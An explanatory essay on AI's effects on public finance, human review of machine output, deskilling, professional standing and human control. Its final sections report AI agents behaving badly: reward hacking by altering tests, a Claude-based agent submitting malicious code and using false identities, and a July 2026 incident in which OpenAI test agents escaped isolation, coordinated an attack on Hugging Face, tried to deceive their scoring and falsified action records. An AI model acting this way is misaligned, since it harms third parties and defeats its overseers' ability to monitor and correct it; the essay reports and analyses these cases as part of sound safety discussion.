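| Tax on capital | Takes part of owners' wealth or investment income | Less saving and investment | Owners can invest in another country |
| Tax on AI use | Adds a charge to AI services or output | Less use of AI, including productive use | Raises little if AI software becomes very cheap |
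| Tax on consumption | Takes a share of what people spend | More evasion and untaxed work at home | Takes a larger share of poor households' income |
| Public wealth fund | The state owns shares and spends the returns | Money to buy the shares | Takes a long time to become large |
| Basic income | Pays everyone the same regular amount | High taxes | May discourage work |
| Wider share ownership | Gives everyone a stake in companies | Existing owners or taxpayers must provide the shares | People may sell their stakes |

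Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, explain why governments would need new taxes at all. Most rely heavily on taxing pay, which raises less as labor's share of income falls. Their formula for the most a government can raise this way is:

**maximum revenue as a share of output = s ÷ (1 + e × s)**

Here s is the labor share and e measures how strongly people's hours of work respond to after-tax pay. If e is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% to 18% of output when the labor share falls from 60% to 20%.

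### Taxes on consumption, capital and AI use

Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing consumption while people still consume most of what the economy produces, because a steady consumption tax doesn't discourage saving. Suppose someone has $100,000 and can earn 10% by investing it for a year. With a 25% tax on purchases, they can buy $80,000 worth of goods now or $88,000 worth next year, so they still gain 10% by waiting. A 25% tax on investment income would reduce that gain to 7.5%.

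The consumption tax also reaches existing fortunes, because their owners pay it whenever they spend. If the government returns the revenue in equal payments, poor households can receive more than they pay, even though they spend a larger share of their income than the rich do. In a model without labor, a sufficiently high consumption tax makes everyone's consumption almost equal. No real government could set the rate that high, because people would evade the tax or make more things at home. A rate of about 37.5% would raise as much as all current US taxes, which is about a quarter of national income.

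Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax is efficient, but they favor taxing capital directly, mainly because a consumption tax would leave the ownership of capital, and the power that comes with it, as concentrated as before. They also worry that the rich would delay spending until a government lowered the rate.

Their own remedy is harder to enforce. If one country raises its capital tax, investors can put their new money elsewhere. If an investor starts with equal amounts of capital in a high-tax and a low-tax country and earns 5% a year, the low-tax country could have twice as much of that capital as the other in about a decade. At a return of 100%, which full automation might make possible, this would take less than a year. A country that attracted so much capital might soon be too powerful for other countries to punish. Owners can't move land, but land and other natural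 resources earn too little for taxes on them to replace a capital tax.

Taxes on AI use can work like either of these taxes, depending on who pays. A tax on tokens that consumers use is a consumption tax. If businesses pay it too, a hospital that uses AI to read scans has a reason to use less of it, even where the AI is worth its cost. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt businesses and, for now, avoid taxing compute and robots. A consumption tax on AI also suits countries that import AI, because they can collect it where the customer lives. Those customers may, however, pay much of the tax through higher prices.

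Growiec and colleagues think a token tax could reduce inequality at first but would eventually raise very little. Because companies can copy software onto any available chip, the researchers expect the income to go to the owners of compute and robots instead. Korinek and Lockwood would tax those assets only later, if AI systems came to use most of the economy's output to build more machines. A consumption tax would then not reach most of that output. Their simple model suggests taxing the AI systems' capital at about 4% a year, which is a common estimate of how much people discount benefits that arrive a year later.

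### Public funds, basic income and shared ownership

Norway has the best-known public wealth fund. Since 1996 it has put oil revenue into the fund, which invests abroad. Its budget rule limits spending from the fund over time to the expected return after inflation, now about 3% a year. The capital therefore remains for later generations, and the income doesn't depend on anyone in Norway having a job.

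Other countries would find it hard to copy Norway's oil fund with AI. Norway's state already had rights to the oil, but a government that wants shares in AI companies usually has to buy them at a price that reflects the profits investors expect, so it gains only if the companies do better than expected. Korinek and Lockwood see owning these shares as a kind of insurance, because they should pay most if AI replaces a lot of labor and tax revenue from wages falls. The fund would also have to be very large. Paying 340 million Americans $1,000 a year at a 3% return would take about $11 trillion, roughly a fifth of the shares and mutual funds that American households own directly.

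A basic income can start immediately, but its full cost recurs every year. Payments equal to 10% of average output per person cost 10% of national income. Consumption is about two-thirds of income, so funding the payments through a consumption tax would raise its rate by about 15 percentage points. Growiec and colleagues report that experiments have generally found small effects on how much people work and positive effects on well-being. But no country has introduced a permanent basic income, and people may respond differently to a payment they expect for life.

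How much a basic income reduces inequality depends on who pays for it. If the money comes from wages, it mostly moves income among workers, while owners contribute little. The payment also has to grow with the economy. If it starts at 10% of average income and never rises, it falls to 1% of the average once incomes have grown tenfold. Owners would have a reason to oppose increases.

Universal basic capital gives everyone shares instead of cash, so payments rise automatically with company profits. One proposal would require large firms to transfer part of their stock to a public fund. Contributions would be based on sales in the country, so firms couldn't avoid them by moving their headquarters. Growiec and colleagues consider shared ownership one of the two policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently. The other is a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and grows with capital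 income.

They add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes. Otherwise, a family that needs money for rent or medical care could sell its shares to a richer one, and ownership would become concentrated again. But the ban would also prevent the family from selling its shares in an emergency, so people without savings might still need unemployment insurance or other cash support.

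## What happens to human skill and judgment when the machine is better

Owning shares or receiving a basic income could replace lost pay, but not the skill and standing people gain from work. Other people depend on that skill too, because many organizations have someone check what a machine produces. The check helps only if that person can tell which of the machine's answers are wrong.

### How a reviewer can make a good machine worse

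Suppose a machine answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. A reviewer reads every answer and can change any of them. She corrects half of the 50 errors, which adds 25 right answers. But she also overturns 4% of the 950 right answers, which removes 38. That leaves 937 right answers, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.7%.

The reviewer isn't careless. She leaves 96% of the right answers alone, but there are 19 of them for every error, so a low rate of false alarms outweighs a high rate of corrections. If a is the machine's accuracy, c the share of its errors she corrects and o the share of its right answers she overturns, then:

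**final accuracy = a + c × (1 − a) − o × a**

The table shows the same reviewer working with different machines.

| Machine alone | Machine with reviewer | Most right answers she can overturn and still help |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82.2% | 21% |
| 80% | 86.8% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 91.4% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 93.7% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 95.5% | 0.5% |

She adds 12 points to the worst machine and takes 3.5 from the best one, although her own ability is the same throughout.

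*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general condition for a person and a more accurate machine to outperform either alone on yes-or-no decisions. If the person accepts every answer on which the two agree, the person's overrides must be right more often than wrong. In the example, only 25 of the reviewer's 63 overrides are right.

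In seven sets of medical data, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The final decisions were more accurate than both the doctors' first diagnoses and the AI's in three of the seven sets. In all three, the doctors alone had been more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI had been more accurate.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest a different problem, which is that doctors often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. Across those four sets, they did so 66% of the time, perhaps because they found it hard to abandon a diagnosis they had already given. They had not stopped correcting the AI, since doctors who were right when it was wrong kept their answer 86% of the time. The AI's advice in these sets was simulated, and doctors might respond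 differently to a system they know.

### What experiments on people and AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large difference. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

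When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One research team tested both situations with the same experimental design. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

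In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first analysis. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, and 0.35 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure rests on only 171 results because most researchers never measured how the AI performed alone. Their experiments can show that AI helps people, but they can't show whether the AI would have done just as well without them.

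AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The update also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so it probably underrepresents the newest models. If better models follow the pattern in the reviewer table, people will find it harder to add anything by second-guessing them.

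People can fail by ignoring a machine's good advice or by following its bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. They scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently made little use of the tool. In other experiments the paper reviews, people reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and doctors with training in AI still followed its incorrect advice.

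Doctors also have a personal reason to agree with the machine. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre points out that someone who wrongly overrules an AI has to defend that decision, so agreeing can seem less risky. A reviewer who always agrees leaves the machine's accuracy at 95% and only makes it look as if the results were checked. The same problem arises when people supervise autonomous agents.

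### Better ways to divide the work

One remedy is to have the person check fewer answers. Suppose the machine flags the 100 of its 1,000 answers with the lowest confidence scores, and these include 30 of its 50 errors. If the same reviewer checks only those, she corrects 15 errors and overturns about 3 right answers. Accuracy rises to 96.2%, and she does a tenth of the work. This depends on confidence scores that tend to be lower for wrong answers, and the reviewer never sees the other 20 errors.

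In the newer experiments, pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments might explain the difference. The Swedish mammography trial also divided the work between AI and radiologists, but nobody measured how the AI would have done alone, so the trial doesn't show how much the radiologists added.

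Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. In the first example, the reviewer catches 25 errors and introduces 38. She is still worth employing if the average error she catches is more than about one and a half times as harmful as the average error she introduces. A hospital might reasonably accept several unnecessary follow-up scans to avoid one missed tumor.

### Loss of skill through disuse

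A reviewer's ability to catch errors depends on skills she may no longer practice. When the machine is right 80% of the time, the reviewer in the table raises accuracy to 86.8%. If her skills decline so that she catches a quarter of the machine's errors instead of half, accuracy falls to 81.8%.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI to point out possible growths on the screen and then used it for only some examinations. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months afterward.

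The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so if AI caused the fall, even long-practiced skills can fade within months. One possible reason is that doctors search less thoroughly when they expect a machine to alert them. Zhou cites a study in which the eyes of people watching colonoscopy videos traveled a shorter distance with AI than without it.

However, the study compared two periods, and other things besides AI changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The department also went through major changes during the study. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. A larger share of the later patients were men, but this can't explain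 the fall, because men are more likely to have adenomas.

Detection was also low with the AI switched on, at 25.3% according to Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds*. The doctors had achieved a higher rate without AI a few months earlier. Either they had lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else had lowered detection in all examinations. Since AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7% across 44 randomized trials, a change in workload or patients probably explains at least part of the fall.

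*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial with a better design. The trial followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
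|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that these doctors did no better afterward than at the start, so they had neither learned from the AI nor lost skill, though three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors showed no significant change, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about five points. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that a large, rapid loss of skill is universal, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

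A loss of skill can be worth accepting. Suppose AI raises the share of examinations in which doctors find adenomas from 28% to 34%, but doctors who get used to it find them in only 22% of examinations without it. Overall detection is still higher than before if the AI runs in more than half of examinations. A hospital where it almost always works has little reason to worry about the lost skill, while one that uses it occasionally might be better off without it.

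### Training experts when machines do the beginners' work

Experienced doctors had their skills before AI arrived, but beginners usually learn by doing simpler parts of the job, which are often the parts AI can take over.

Suppose a trainee lawyer costs a firm $90,000 a year and does research and drafting worth $80,000, so training her costs the firm $10,000 a year. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, her work is worth only $5,000 to the firm, and training her costs $85,000 a year. The firm might still pay this if she stayed for twenty years. But once she is trained, a rival that has spent nothing on training can offer her a higher salary.

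Each firm therefore has a reason to stop training and hire experts from elsewhere. If they all do so, a shortage appears only when the existing experts retire, and firms can't end it quickly if it takes ten years to train a replacement. Firms are hiring fewer young workers in jobs exposed to AI, which could be an early sign of this, although AI may not be the main cause.

Training fewer people isn't necessarily a mistake. If machines can do the experts' work too by the time today's trainees would have qualified, the firms will have saved money. If they can't, clients will face a shortage of experts that no single firm had enough reason to prevent. Governments or professional bodies could share the cost of training, as governments often do for doctors, or trainees could accept lower pay, though that would favor people with rich parents.

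Trainees also have to do some of the work themselves, even when AI could do it faster. The Norwegian trial suggests that using a good machine doesn't automatically teach people to manage without it. The MIT mathematician Etingof (2026) advises students to use AI to learn more mathematics and to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with it. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) recommends that universities rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. These show what a student understands, which a paper may not do if an AI wrote it.

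### Learning from a better player

The history of the board game Go shows that people can improve by learning from a machine that beats them. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Similar programs soon became available to everyone. Shin and colleagues (2023) used one to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved significantly after such programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these were better than new moves had been in the past.

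Go players have several advantages over the doctors in the colonoscopy studies. They choose every move themselves and can then use the program to see how much each one helped or hurt their chances. Because they can't use the program during a tournament, they have to remember what they learned from it. A doctor's screen highlights a growth before she has finished looking, so she never learns whether she would have found it herself.

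Human help became less useful to chess programs as the programs improved. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For some years afterward, a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone, and in 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament open to such teams. Chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes its play worse, just as the reviewer made the results of the most accurate machines worse.

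Far more people play chess now than when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. As in other sports, players and spectators want a contest between people, which a stronger program doesn't provide. That contest depends on organizers being able to catch players who secretly use a program.

Some people are not satisfied with being the best human. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the top player, there would still be an opponent he could not defeat.

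### Mathematicians and the loss of standing

Mathematicians are now in a similar position, but no rule keeps AI out of their work. Three doctoral students at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions and published the results in October 2026. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 70% of respondents said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, while 9% said they had become more likely to.

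Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to do so. Participation was voluntary, and worried people may have been more likely to respond, so the figures don't represent all young mathematicians. Some respondents may feel differently once the initial shock has passed.

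Part of the worry is about jobs. About 76% of survey respondents expected AI to make permanent academic positions harder to get. WashU's *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* distinguishes this threat to careers from the threat to what mathematics is for. The survey contains signs of both. About 77% felt less motivated to do research, and a similar share would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. When AI solves a problem, everyone else gains, but the mathematician who worked on it loses the chance to work it out and the credit for solving it first.

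Competition for credit also explains why people use a tool they dislike. About 55% of those who had tried AI in their research didn't like using it. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), more than 60% of users paid for subscriptions themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month, mostly because they were afraid of falling behind. If every competitor buys the same subscription, none gets ahead, although mathematics as a whole may advance faster.

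Some respondents had stopped talking about unfinished work in case a colleague used AI to finish it first. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the group was studying and came back with an AI-generated proof. Such secrecy could make research less pleasant and also slow it, because mathematicians often make progress by discussing problems they can't yet solve.

The survey took place before Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. DeepTech reports that an Italian mathematician who had worked on the problem for almost twelve years then rushed out an unfinished manuscript. The proof was about 17 million lines of code. A computer had confirmed every step, but people had not yet had time to understand the proof.

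Etingof and Gerovitch think mathematicians can find work interpreting such results. They want the profession to give less credit for being first and more for understanding, judgment and explanation. This would help mathematicians' standing, but AI may also learn to explain proofs better than people do. It can't understand a proof for someone else, though, so a student who wants to know why a theorem is true still has to learn it, however good the teacher is.

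### A hobby that lost its community

Losing the purpose of an activity can hurt people who never earned money from it. Hobbyists decompile video games, which means recreating the source code of the finished program, to preserve them, modify them or run them on new machines. A single game used to take a group of volunteers years. The website decomp.dev displayed the percentage of each project that was complete so that volunteers could watch it rise.

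On October 15, 2026, the game decompilation site decomp.dev announced that it was closing. Its administrator, quoted in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), acknowledged that AI could speed up the work significantly but said it had turned the progress display into "a hollow numbers game". People with AI subscriptions were copying volunteers' unfinished projects and rushing out versions that barely worked. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) also reports complaints about such abuse. The closure was partial. According to *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026), the site hid its public list and stopped accepting new projects but kept tracking existing ones on their own pages.

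People who want to play or preserve old games gain from the faster work, but the volunteers lost a shared project in which every small step had mattered. A measure of consumer surplus could include that gain but would miss the volunteers' loss, because nobody paid to take part.

The volunteers could in theory continue without AI, as chess players do. But unlike a chess game, a decompiled game has a purpose outside itself, because other people want it, and they don't mind who makes it. The site's administrator also couldn't keep track of which projects were mainly human work, and without knowing this, a community can't easily reserve its recognition for people.

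### Which activities keep their value

Whether an activity keeps its value depends on what people want from it.

| Activity | What people want | Effect of a better machine |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a contract | An accurate text | Clients have little reason to want a person's version |
| Checking a machine's diagnoses | Fewer errors | The check loses value unless the person knows which answers are wrong |
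| Playing in a chess tournament | A contest between people | Little, if organizers can detect cheating |
| Studying mathematics | Understanding it oneself | The machine may teach, but the student still has to learn |
| Decompiling a game as a hobby | A working game and a shared effort | The game comes sooner, but the effort seems pointless |

People often have several reasons for doing the same activity. A mathematician may want to know whether a theorem is true, understand why, and be the first to prove it. AI helps with checking whether it is true, can help with understanding why, and makes being first much harder. A mathematician who mainly wants to understand may therefore welcome AI, while a more competitive colleague may give up because of it.

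An activity can also remain valuable to the people who do it even if it doesn't pay them. Aougab (2026) argues in *Navigating the AI crisis* that mathematics is by definition a human practice, so it would not survive if all that remained were a supply of machine-made truths. That is a good reason for people to keep studying it, but a government that funds mathematics for its uses in engineering could accept the argument and still pay fewer mathematicians. Few chess players earn a living from the game, and the rest can enjoy it after an hour's instruction. Research mathematics takes years of full-time study, so few people could keep it up as a hobby unless they had another income and a lot of free time.

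## How people can lose control over systems that outperform them

A reviewer who can't tell which of a machine's answers are wrong can still stop using the machine. The last of the four claims in the favorable argument is that people keep the ability to correct their machines or stop using them. They could lose this ability gradually, by coming to depend on the machines, or suddenly, if a capable system pursued a goal of its own and resisted correction.

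### Employing people more capable than oneself

People already benefit from others who are more able than they are. Patients can leave their surgeon, shareholders can vote out directors, and ministers can overrule officials who know the subject better. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, expects people to direct AI in the same way. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says "we will still be their boss" even if AI is better at solving individual problems. He compares a scientist using AI to a professor supervising a doctoral student. The professor suggests a question, and the student may return with an idea the professor hadn't thought of.

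LeCun has also argued that intelligence doesn't create a desire to rule. Humans, chimpanzees and wolves compete for rank because they evolved in groups with hierarchies, while orangutans, which are clever but live mostly alone, don't. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, adds that physicists don't run the world despite their intelligence. AI companies train models to be good at valuable tasks such as coding, which is different from training them to gain power.

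These are good reasons to doubt that every very intelligent machine would want to rule, but a system could still seek control because it helps achieve another goal. In *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a LessWrong discussion of LeCun's argument, someone who has run several companies says they never wanted to dominate anyone, but found authority over other people useful for achieving the goals they had promised shareholders.

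LeCun also expects AI to remain a tool for a long time because he thinks today's language models are poor at planning. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 make his argument less reassuring, although they are weak evidence about planning in the physical world.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, base their optimism on how technologies spread. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. New methods must first be turned into products, and organizations then take much longer to adopt them. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to keep most of the control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarizes their view as saying that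 keeping control requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Organizations may be able to do what this view expects and still choose not to, because people will work on controlling AI only if someone finds it worth paying them.

### How machines differ from employees

Employers control skilled staff partly through the law. An accountant who steals can lose her salary, license and freedom, but a court can't punish an AI model. A court can make the model's developer pay damages, which gives the developer a reason to be careful, but no company could pay for the damage a catastrophe would cause.

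Employees also share most of their employer's basic interests. An engineer who cuts corners at a chemical plant may live nearby and drink water that the plant could pollute. Even a dishonest employee usually wants the economy, the food supply and the government to keep working. An AI system may not share any of these interests.

The need for many people's cooperation has always been an obstacle to serious wrongdoing, and replacing those people with copies of one AI model weakens it. Suppose a fraud requires ten employees to cooperate, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is one in ten billion. Ten copies of one AI model in the same situation will usually decide alike, so if each also has a 10% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree could be close to 10%. Real employees influence one another, and a dishonest manager can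 choose compliant ones, so the true difference is smaller.

Copying also has an advantage, because a developer who finds a flaw in one copy of a system can repair them all, whereas an employer can't retrain every dishonest accountant at once.

Geoffrey Hinton, who made the forecast about radiologists, compares people supervising a much more intelligent AI to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports this comparison and his remark that nature offers few examples of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones. Patients and shareholders can keep some control over people with more expertise because they have help. A patient can't judge a surgeon's work, but other surgeons can, and they advise the hospital, the licensing board and the court. If AI becomes better than every human expert, the only equally capable reviewer will be another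 AI, which may have the same flaws as the one it reviews.

### How control can erode gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that ordinary competition could be enough to make people lose influence over society's most important systems, even without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile machine.

Suppose several banks use AI to assess loan applications, and an employee takes ten minutes to check each decision before the AI assesses the next application. The table shows how many more applications a bank can handle if it drops the check.

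| Machine's time per application | Employee's time per application | Extra applications without the check |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 17% |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 100% |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1,000% |

The employee works equally fast in every row, but the check becomes the slowest step as the machine improves. A bank can hire more people to check applications, but a rival that doesn't pay reviewers can offer cheaper loans. If the machine rarely makes mistakes, the rival loses little by trusting it. The bank's managers may be right that the check no longer improves decisions, since reviewers can make an accurate machine's decisions worse.

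The check also keeps people in the bank who understand lending well enough to take over from the machine, a benefit that doesn't appear in the bank's accounts. If all banks drop the check, the financial system may depend on machines that nobody can replace. A bank that keeps it pays the full cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, so a rule for all banks would work better than appealing to each one separately.

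Dependence then makes the machine more expensive to withdraw. In the first year, the bank's former loan officers are still available, and returning to the old procedure costs perhaps $2 million. After five years they have left, and rebuilding the department costs $50 million. If a flaw in the AI does $20 million of damage, withdrawing it is worthwhile in the first year but not after five years. Even in the first year, the bank has no financial reason to withdraw the AI if borrowers bear more than $18 million of the damage.

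Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider the same problem for a whole economy. If a new technology turns out to be disastrous, some sectors that adopted it may be unable to switch away from it, despite the damage to society. The legal right to turn off a machine is of little use if doing so would also stop hospitals, banks or the power grid from working.

### Bargaining power and political power

Firms and governments may come to need people less. In the office example based on Restrepo's model, pay leveled off as the number of machines grew. The next table shows what happens in that office if everybody stops working.

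| Machine-hours | Reports with people working | Reports without them | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 1,167 | 333 | 71% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 1,667 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 17,500 | 16,667 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 167,500 | 166,667 | 0.5% |

Pay is the same in the last four rows, but the owners' loss from a strike falls from most of their output to almost nothing. In this example, that loss equals the labor share, so a falling labor share can weaken workers even when their pay stays the same.

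Erik Brynjolfsson describes a version of this problem in his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap." As machines become better substitutes for workers, people lose economic and political bargaining power and depend more on whoever controls the technology. He calls this a trap because people without power can't easily change the outcome. He recommends building AI that extends what people can do, so that its owners still need them.

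In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, the economist rejects the idea that augmentation is good and automation is bad. A navigation app, for example, automates a skill that London's taxi drivers spent years acquiring, but it lets many other people drive for a living. This is a good objection to judging products by whether they imitate people, but the danger of the trap remains, because the other drivers gain only while human drivers are still needed.

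*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the argument to governments. The name refers to the "resource curse", in which rulers who can live on oil revenue have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's schooling and later collects an extra $300,000 in taxes on her pay. Even a selfish government would fund her schooling. If AI lowers future wages so much that the extra tax is only $30,000, the government would fund it only if it cared about the child for her own sake or feared losing her parents' votes.

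Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Retired people are another encouraging example, because they produce little for the market but still vote and receive pensions. However, their position is safer because younger people expect to retire too. Governments also depend on officials, police officers and soldiers who can refuse orders. If AI replaced them too, a leader could ignore an election with the consent of far fewer people.

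The economist Roger Myerson warns in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that higher productivity from AI could concentrate power globally and undermine political institutions. He recommends strengthening the local foundations of these institutions. Spreading the ownership of machines would also help, because owners have bargaining power that workers may lose.

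*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption may be wrong, because AI needs chip factories, power plants and investors, all of which depend on a stable society. Voters who lose their jobs could also block data centers long before their votes stop mattering. But such resistance has to come early enough, and it becomes harder as people depend more on AI. The theory of gradual loss is better at explaining why people might lose control than at predicting how fast, and no country has yet gone through the whole process.

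### How control could fail suddenly

People could also lose control of a system before they come to depend on it, if it is capable enough and its goal is wrong. Developers can't write down everything they want from an AI system, so they train it with a score. Suppose a coding agent receives a point whenever a program passes a set of tests. It can get the point by repairing the program or by changing the tests. If the scoring system doesn't detect changes to the tests, training rewards both, and the agent may learn to do whichever is easier.

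Human ratings have a similar weakness, because a system that produces answers people like isn't necessarily pursuing the goals they intended. Paul Christiano helped develop a widely used method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Field reports that Christiano and Hinton called this method a temporary fix in lectures in Toronto in November 2026.

When a weak system has the wrong goal, its developers can usually see the mistake and retrain it. A more capable system may be able to predict that retraining would stop it from reaching its goal. It then has a reason to hide what it is doing, keep its access to computers and acquire more resources. These steps help with almost any goal, so a system could take them without anything like an animal's drive to dominate. If it can also act faster than people can respond, people may not get another chance to correct its goal.

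Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude submitted malicious code to a real software project. When the project's maintainer objected, the agent used false identities to make the request seem reasonable. The agent was trying to complete a task, but its motive made little difference to the maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted.

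### The July 2026 incident

A larger incident occurred at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

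OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models.

Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway and soon found answers that would have worked. But they wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained the answers, so they kept looking for ways to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports Cotra's observation that the agents kept coordinating even after finding the answers.

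The agents cooperated much as a human organization might. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments during the time it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and some joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found only small-scale falsification, in about 7% of the records they evaluated.

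The incident is strong evidence that a badly chosen goal can lead many agents to cooperate against their operator's wishes. It also weakens the comparison between agents and staff, because an employer would rarely find hundreds of employees willing to attack another company over a test score. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the findings suggests they wanted lasting power. Most of the agents that OpenAI started did not take part, although many may never have discovered the others.

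The investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. They used AI agents to analyze the huge volume of records, and these agents were often unreliable, so some of the figures are approximate. But the main findings don't depend on OpenAI's account, because the team had messages from the agents under investigation and more than a thousand records of those agents' reasoning.

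### How large the risk is

Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, was low for its models as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

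Anthropic had the right to veto this review, so the criticism in it is more credible than the reassurance. Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions.

In November, METR assessed the risk from AI that speeds up AI research, with much greater access to Anthropic's data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concludes that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

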